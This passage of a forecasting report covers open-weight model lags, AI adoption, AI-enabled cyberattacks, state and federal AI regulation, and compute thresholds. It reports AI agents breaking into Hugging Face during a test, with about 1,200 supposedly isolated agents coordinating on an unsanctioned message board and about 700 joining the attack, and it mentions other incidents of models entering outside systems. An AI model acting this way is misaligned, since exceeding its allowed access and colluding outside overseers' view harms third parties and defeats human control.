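| Open-weight, capabilities index, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight, public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight, private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| One consumer graphics card, August 2025 | 6–12 months | Epoch AI |

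For most purposes, a forecaster could assume that an open-weight model will match today's best released model in about six to ten months. The lag can differ by skill. For example, it was about seven months in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### Why adoption takes longer than access

The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of about 300 between March 2023 and December 2024, and free chatbots were available throughout. Yet only about a quarter of American firms reported using AI in autumn 2026. Token prices were probably not the main obstacle for most of the others.

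Reliability is one obstacle. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. The tasks and the standard came from a single organisation, but the result shows that a model can lead on benchmarks without being ready to take over a job.

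Organisations also have to change how they work. In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt those products are separate stages, each with its own speed limit. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the whole factory around electric power. Testing and regulation slow adoption further in areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine.

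One objection to the essay is that AI needs no new power lines or machines, because it reaches users through computers and phones they already have. This helps to explain why 45% of American workers said in May 2026 that they used generative AI for their jobs. But reorganising a department around AI is harder than using a chatbot, and the evidence on deeper use fits the essay better. In McKinsey's survey, use of AI agents beyond the pilot stage grew at large organisations but not at smaller ones.

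Organisational delays also limit how much adoption speeds up when prices fall faster. A company that needs two years to test a system, train staff and change its procedures, and starts only when the task's price reaches $500, adopts after 4.9 years if the price falls by a factor of 5 each year. With a factor of 10, it adopts after 4.0 years, which is only 18% sooner. A company that prepares while the task is still expensive could save up to two years, but it risks the price never falling far enough.

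Adoption itself can be extrapolated with a similar formula, using the odds of adoption (adopters for each non-adopter) in place of cost:

t = ln(target odds / current odds) / ln(annual growth factor of the odds)

In the Census Bureau's survey, the odds that a firm uses AI grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year under the old question wording, from autumn 2023 to September 2025, and have grown at a similar rate under the new wording. If the odds grow by a factor of 1.6 a year, the share of firms using AI would rise from 25% to 50% in 2.3 years, by early 2029, and reach 80% in early 2032. A factor of 1.5 or 1.7 would move the 50% date by only a few months.

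The steady growth under both wordings makes this forecast more credible than most price forecasts, but it rests on only three years of data. Firms' own plans, the other main guide, cover only the next six months and were slightly too low in autumn 2026. The forecast counts a firm as using AI if it did so at all in the past two weeks. Even if 80% of firms used AI by 2032, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that deeper changes take decades. Spending per employee and the use of agents outside technology companies would be better tests of their argument.

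### Cyberattacks

Attackers don't need to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator, so they may adopt a cheap capability sooner than the organisations they target. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, a model completed the attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. By December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest network in every completed run, without human help.

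GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per run. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore doesn't show that an ordinary customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

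At $168, price is no longer much of a barrier. If it fell by a factor of 5 each year, it would reach $17 in 1.4 years, but few attackers who would pay $17 would be put off by $168. The date when a comparable model becomes available without effective safeguards matters more. Open weights make this possible, because users can remove a model's safeguards and run it where no provider can monitor them.

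In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best models from February. On a simulated 32-step attack, it got only as far as a model from November 2025. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has few such simulations, but long attacks are closer to what a real attacker would need to carry out.

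Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research estimated it at 5.7 months and also found that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures are right, open models can complete cyber tasks about half as long as those the leading models can. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

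Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag for GLM-5.3 is a better basis for a forecast than a single benchmark because it combines several tests. A single test can make the gap seem to disappear. In Z.ai's August results, reported by Axios, GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known security flaws but trailed both on a test of exploiting flaws.

AISI had published tests of GPT-6 Astra by 28 September 2026. An open-weight model that matched it four to seven months after that date would appear between late January and late April 2027. This range may be too early. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made from April onwards. After such a jump, the lag keeps growing until an open-weight model catches up, so an average from a period without large jumps can be too short.

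Open-weight models were also cheaper to run in AISI's tests. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 came out four months after the Claude model it was paired with, and DeepSeek V4-Pro five months after, so the annualized drops in cost would be about 15-fold and 9,000-fold. The second figure is useless for forecasting because it mostly reflects DeepSeek's low prices and a gap of only five months.

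Evidence of real attacks is less clear. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found in August that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. But Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos polled American adults in June and September and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. The polls could easily miss attacks on companies and governments, and they don't cover most of the autumn.

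In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to the trade publication CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The immediate danger therefore came from older abilities becoming cheap, the access effect Pilz and colleagues describe.

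The lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar models, but four to seven months is too short for an organisation that needs a year to replace an old system. Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers before every user has installed the update. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. After AISI's December result, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

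## Forecasting how governments will respond

Prices and adoption rates mostly change gradually enough to extrapolate. Government action on AI in 2026 was harder to predict because much of it came during a seven-week period in autumn and little of it involved a new law.

### What a count of bills missed in 2026

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered outside systems. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune.

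The main responses came in autumn. Reuters and the law firm Arnold & Porter described the White House accord, the Los Angeles Times reported California's lawsuit, and Political Wire cited CNBC's count of the local votes.

| Date | Event | What a count of bills would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | AI companies sign a voluntary accord with President Trump | Nothing, because the accord is not a law |
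| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Nothing about the result, though state bills pointed to some campaign issues |
| 3 November | Voters oppose data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures | Very little, because the number of state data-centre laws had hardly changed |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack | Nothing, because the state sued without passing a new law |

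The content of state laws was a better warning of the data-centre votes than the number of laws. States had passed 28 data-centre laws by 1 July 2026, up from 27 by the same date in 2025. But Babwah Brennen explains that for 15 years such laws had mostly granted tax breaks, while many of the 2026 laws increased state control or protected residents from higher electricity bills. Dozens of cities had also paused construction, which a count of state laws doesn't include.

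Bill counts showed that rules for companion chatbots were spreading. They also showed that states were still passing AI laws despite Trump's December 2025 order against state regulation.

### Do laws follow use?

The yearly figures don't fit well with the idea that governments regulate AI as more people use it and run into its problems. The AI Index's count of state AI laws rose by 82 in 2024 and by only 19 in 2025, while AI use by American firms grew faster in 2025 than in 2024. However, a few yearly totals can't rule out that laws follow use with a delay.

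ARI's *AI Laws and AI Adoption* (2025) compares state laws with how often residents search for ChatGPT, a rough proxy for use. Residents of states without AI laws did not search for it more, and in some of those states they searched less than average. ARI concludes that AI laws don't hold back use. The same pattern could appear if heavy use led to laws, or if some states happened to have more of both.

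*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found that the states that introduced the most AI bills were either Democratic-leaning with younger populations or high-income with Democratic governors. Young and well-off people also tend to use AI more, so AI use and legislation could rise together without one causing the other.

The share of American firms using AI rose fairly steadily in 2026, to 25% by early November. The increase may help explain why AI became an election issue, but not why the accord and the lawsuit came when they did.

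### Do incidents lead to regulation?

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that draws attention to a problem. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland adds that the public and policymakers learn of such an event at almost the same time. He found that oil spills, earthquakes and other disasters had more effect on policy when organised groups were ready to push for change. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989, for example, helped end a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later.

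The AI break-ins only partly fit this description, because companies often knew about them long before anyone else. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age. LawAI, a legal research institute, called for mandatory incident reporting, arguing that AI companies' voluntary reports had proved insufficient.

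California's lawsuit is the clearest case of an incident leading to government action, because the state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The evidence that the attack led to the accord is weaker, because Trump signed it two months after the attack but also five weeks before the midterms. The day before he signed it, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) had said that neither Congress nor the president was likely to act before the elections, which proved correct only for Congress.

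Congress's failure to pass a law by December is not strong evidence against the theory. If Congress took as long as it did after the Exxon Valdez spill, a law would come in December 2027.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 70% of the experts surveyed said a serious accident would make AI governance more coherent, and only 9% expected minimal consequences. These are opinions about a hypothetical event, and "more coherent" doesn't necessarily mean stricter.

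### Elections and public opinion

AI became a more partisan issue in state legislatures between 2019 and 2022. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) studied 32 final votes on AI bills and found that by 2022 the parties voted more along party lines on AI than on the average bill. Democrats and liberals were more likely to support bills that protect consumers, while votes on bills to promote the AI industry had no clear partisan pattern.

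Party control matters less for whether a state passes any AI law. By July 2026, 69% of states under full Democratic control (the governorship and both legislative chambers) had passed one, compared with 61% of states under full Republican control.

Parinandi and colleagues also found that states were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. They suggest that legislators feared appearing to promote a technology that voters associate with job losses. This may no longer hold, because the data end in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, and by 2026 candidates of both parties were campaigning on AI and jobs. The inflation result is also weak because the study uses the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year and so is hard to separate from anything else that changed nationally over those few years.

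The data-centre votes are the most direct example of public opinion shaping policy in 2026. Capital B reported that opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so the agents' break-ins don't explain the result.

The effects of the congressional elections will take longer to appear, because the new Congress first meets in January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the differences between state laws.

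### Do states copy one another?

*Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (2018) defines policy diffusion as governments basing decisions on policies already adopted elsewhere. A government may imitate a policy, face pressure to adopt it, or come to share the views of governments that already have it.

Early evidence shows little diffusion of AI laws between states. Parinandi and colleagues found that a state was not significantly more likely to adopt an AI law after a neighbouring state did. But their data include only 27 enacted bills, too few to detect a moderate effect. The test also treats all AI laws alike, so a task force in one state and a ban on biased algorithms in the next would count as diffusion.

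States rarely copy text from each other's AI bills, and what they do copy is mostly definitions, according to *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, which examines more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,804 state and federal bills with model bills, templates that outside groups write for legislators. Only a handful of bills each year resembled a civil rights group's template. Bills resembling a template from Workday, a business software company, became much less common in 2025.

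Policy ideas spread between states more readily than exact wording. California and New York passed companion chatbot laws in 2025, and most of the 14 that followed in 2026 build on them. The two states also passed safety laws for frontier models. In early 2026, IAPP listed six states with bills on catastrophic risks from AI models: Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. The Massachusetts bill copied California's text, but by July Illinois was the only one of the six to have passed a full frontier safety bill, and it added yearly outside audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that the Illinois bill had become law by October.

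The first state laws on AI help predict which subjects other states will take up, but not how many states will pass a law. Chatbot rules have spread to both Republican-led and Democratic-led states, while all three frontier safety laws come from Democratic-led states. Chatbot rules therefore probably have a better chance than frontier safety rules of becoming federal law.

Critics and supporters describe this spread differently. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* criticizes a "patchwork" of chatbot laws with different definitions and compliance rules. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* reports growing agreement on goals such as transparency and safety. Both can be right, because states can share a goal and still impose different duties on the same company.

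Study committees may be another early sign of regulation. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts 31 states with AI committees and cites earlier research showing that such states were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. Committees may help write those laws, or states that already want to regulate may be more likely to set up committees.

### How much influence does industry have?

AI companies have become more prominent in policymaking. Stanford HAI reports that industry's share of witnesses at congressional AI hearings rose from 13% in 2017–18 to 37% in 2025. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* cites a Politico report that one California AI bill resulted from months of intense discussions with the industry.

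States weakened several broad AI laws before they took effect. Texas removed most duties on private companies from its 2025 AI law before passing it. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, delayed it in 2025 and greatly narrowed it in 2026. According to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026), governors vetoed or otherwise blocked wide-ranging bills that they considered too burdensome for the industry, and legislators returned with narrower ones.

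The accord also fits this account. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but the accord created no legal duties.

However, industry pressure has limits. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and the data-centre industry won only one of the local votes, in Harwood, North Dakota. Many companies want a single national standard but still don't have one. Jones (2026), writing for a technology trade association in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, calls for one and expects more state laws in 2027. Overall, industry pressure explains the form of regulation better than its timing.

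### How many AI laws will states pass in 2027?

By New York University's count, states passed 159 AI laws in 2025 and will pass about 147 in 2026 if the second half of the year matches that of 2025. A projection for 2027 also has to allow for the four states, including Texas, that hold regular sessions only in odd years:

1. Those four states passed about 31 of the 159 laws in 2025, so the other 46 passed about 128.
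2. The 46 states' total rose from 128 to an estimated 147 in 2026, or by 15%.
3. Another 15% rise would bring it to 169 in 2027.
4. If the four states' total also grows by 15% a year, they will pass 41 laws when they return.

The projected total is 210. Other ways of extending past totals give very different results:

| Method | Projected laws in 2027 |
|---|---|
| No growth after 2026, but the four states return | 178 |
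| Growth of 15% a year, with the four states returning | 210 |
| MultiState's 2024–25 growth rate continues | 305 |
| The AI Index's average growth rate for 2023–25 continues | 459 |

The last two methods would also have predicted 209 and 262 laws for 2026, far more than the half-year count suggests, so 178 and 210 are the more plausible projections. But the 15% growth rate comes from a single pair of years, one of them partly estimated, so a total between 150 and 300 would not be surprising.

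Federal pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, could make the projection too high. In MultiState's 2025 data, 28 of 144 laws put duties on private AI developers and users. If Congress banned such state laws early in 2027, removing the same share would lower the projection from 210 to 169. If the ban also covered deepfake laws, only about 71 would remain. A ban limited to frontier models would hardly change the total, though it would block some of the most demanding state laws.

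States might also pass more laws on subjects that a federal ban left open. Trump's December 2025 order told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states, but exempted child safety and data centres. Babwah Brennen finds that state lawmakers then shifted towards these subjects, although both would probably have attracted attention anyway.

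The change in Congress could raise or lower the total. Continued deadlock would leave AI regulation to the states, while a compromise could combine federal safety rules with pre-emption of state laws. Any such compromise would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. States might also pass laws to help enforce new federal rules, which would raise the total without creating a separate policy.

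Even an accurate forecast of the total number of laws would be a poor guide to how strict they are. About 81% of the laws that MultiState counted for 2025 put no duties on private AI companies. Colorado's 2026 law, which reduces companies' duties, adds one to the total, the same as Illinois's audit requirement. A better forecast would separately predict how many laws put duties on private companies and how many weaken existing duties.

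### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) as a three-year survey. LEAP collects predictions from AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, participants were asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

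Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This did not count toward the question because both models were already out. In July, Babwah Brennen wrote that the Trump administration had recently "restricted or delayed" releases of cutting-edge models on national-security grounds. If that included a formal order before a first release, and if national security counts as safety, the question may already have resolved as yes.

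Panellists who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, and to EU enforcement powers that took effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later one argued that companies' voluntary restraint makes government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how products are used instead of blocking their release.

The panel doesn't seem to expect governments to wait for a disaster before restricting releases. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying these gives a roughly 16% chance of such an event by 2031, far below the 50% chance of a release restriction by 2030.

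Forecasts with earlier deadlines provide a limited track record:

- The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* asked whether a law that substantively regulates AI, or authorises its regulation, would pass before 1 January 2026. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows a consensus of 1% with 26 days left. Congress was still stalled in June 2026, so the forecast was evidently right, but it was also easy so close to the deadline.
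- State of AI's *Federal vs state AI regulation* reviews a prediction that Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. The order came, though it directed lawsuits against state laws instead of banning them outright. The court has not ruled.
- Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027*, a market that uses play money, gave pre-emption a 24% chance, down from 38% earlier. It had only 13 traders. Even a narrow clause that overrides some state AI laws would count as yes, so that outcome might barely affect the projection of 210 laws.

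Small groups are also a problem for conditional forecasts. In *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI*, each median comes from five or six workshop participants, so one person changing their mind can move the result noticeably.

### Why fixed thresholds lose coverage

Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computing, so a later model can be as capable as a regulated one and still fall below the threshold.

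Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with C₀ operations, and that the computing needed to reproduce it falls by a factor of G each year. The time until someone can train an equally capable model below a threshold T is:

t = ln(C₀ / T) / ln G

| Computing used by the first model | Time if G is 6 | Time if G is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the threshold | 5 months | 8 months |
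| 5 times the threshold | 11 months | 18 months |
| 10 times the threshold | 15 months | 25 months |

The sixfold rate is Epoch AI's estimate for recent models. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with an estimated one-eleventh of the compute, so a threshold set at half of GPT-5's compute would have covered GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5.

A threshold based on training cost loses coverage faster than one based on computing, because hardware also gets cheaper. If the computing needed to train an equally capable model falls sixfold a year and hardware costs fall by 30% a year, the training cost falls by a factor of about 8.6 a year. For a model that costs five times the threshold, an equally capable model could then be trained for less than the threshold in nine months, instead of the 11 it would take if hardware costs stayed the same.

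Fixed thresholds still cover the leading developers, whose training budgets keep growing. Those developers usually reach new abilities first, so governments can use the rules to learn about those abilities early. But the thresholds lose coverage of the smaller developers who reproduce the abilities later.

Governments can lower a compute threshold, but if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the threshold would have to fall 36-fold in two years to keep covering that capability. It would then also cover many models with no dangerous abilities. The European Commission can adjust its threshold and designate individual models below it, which avoids some of this problem. California also limits SB 53's main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A revenue threshold doesn't become outdated as algorithms improve, but it leaves out small companies with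 capable models.

A government that waits for an incident before it writes such a rule may therefore act too late to contain the ability involved. Suppose a model trained with five times the eventual threshold causes an incident, and the law takes 17 months to pass, as the Oil Pollution Act did. Other developers could then train an equally capable model below the threshold about six months before the law passes.
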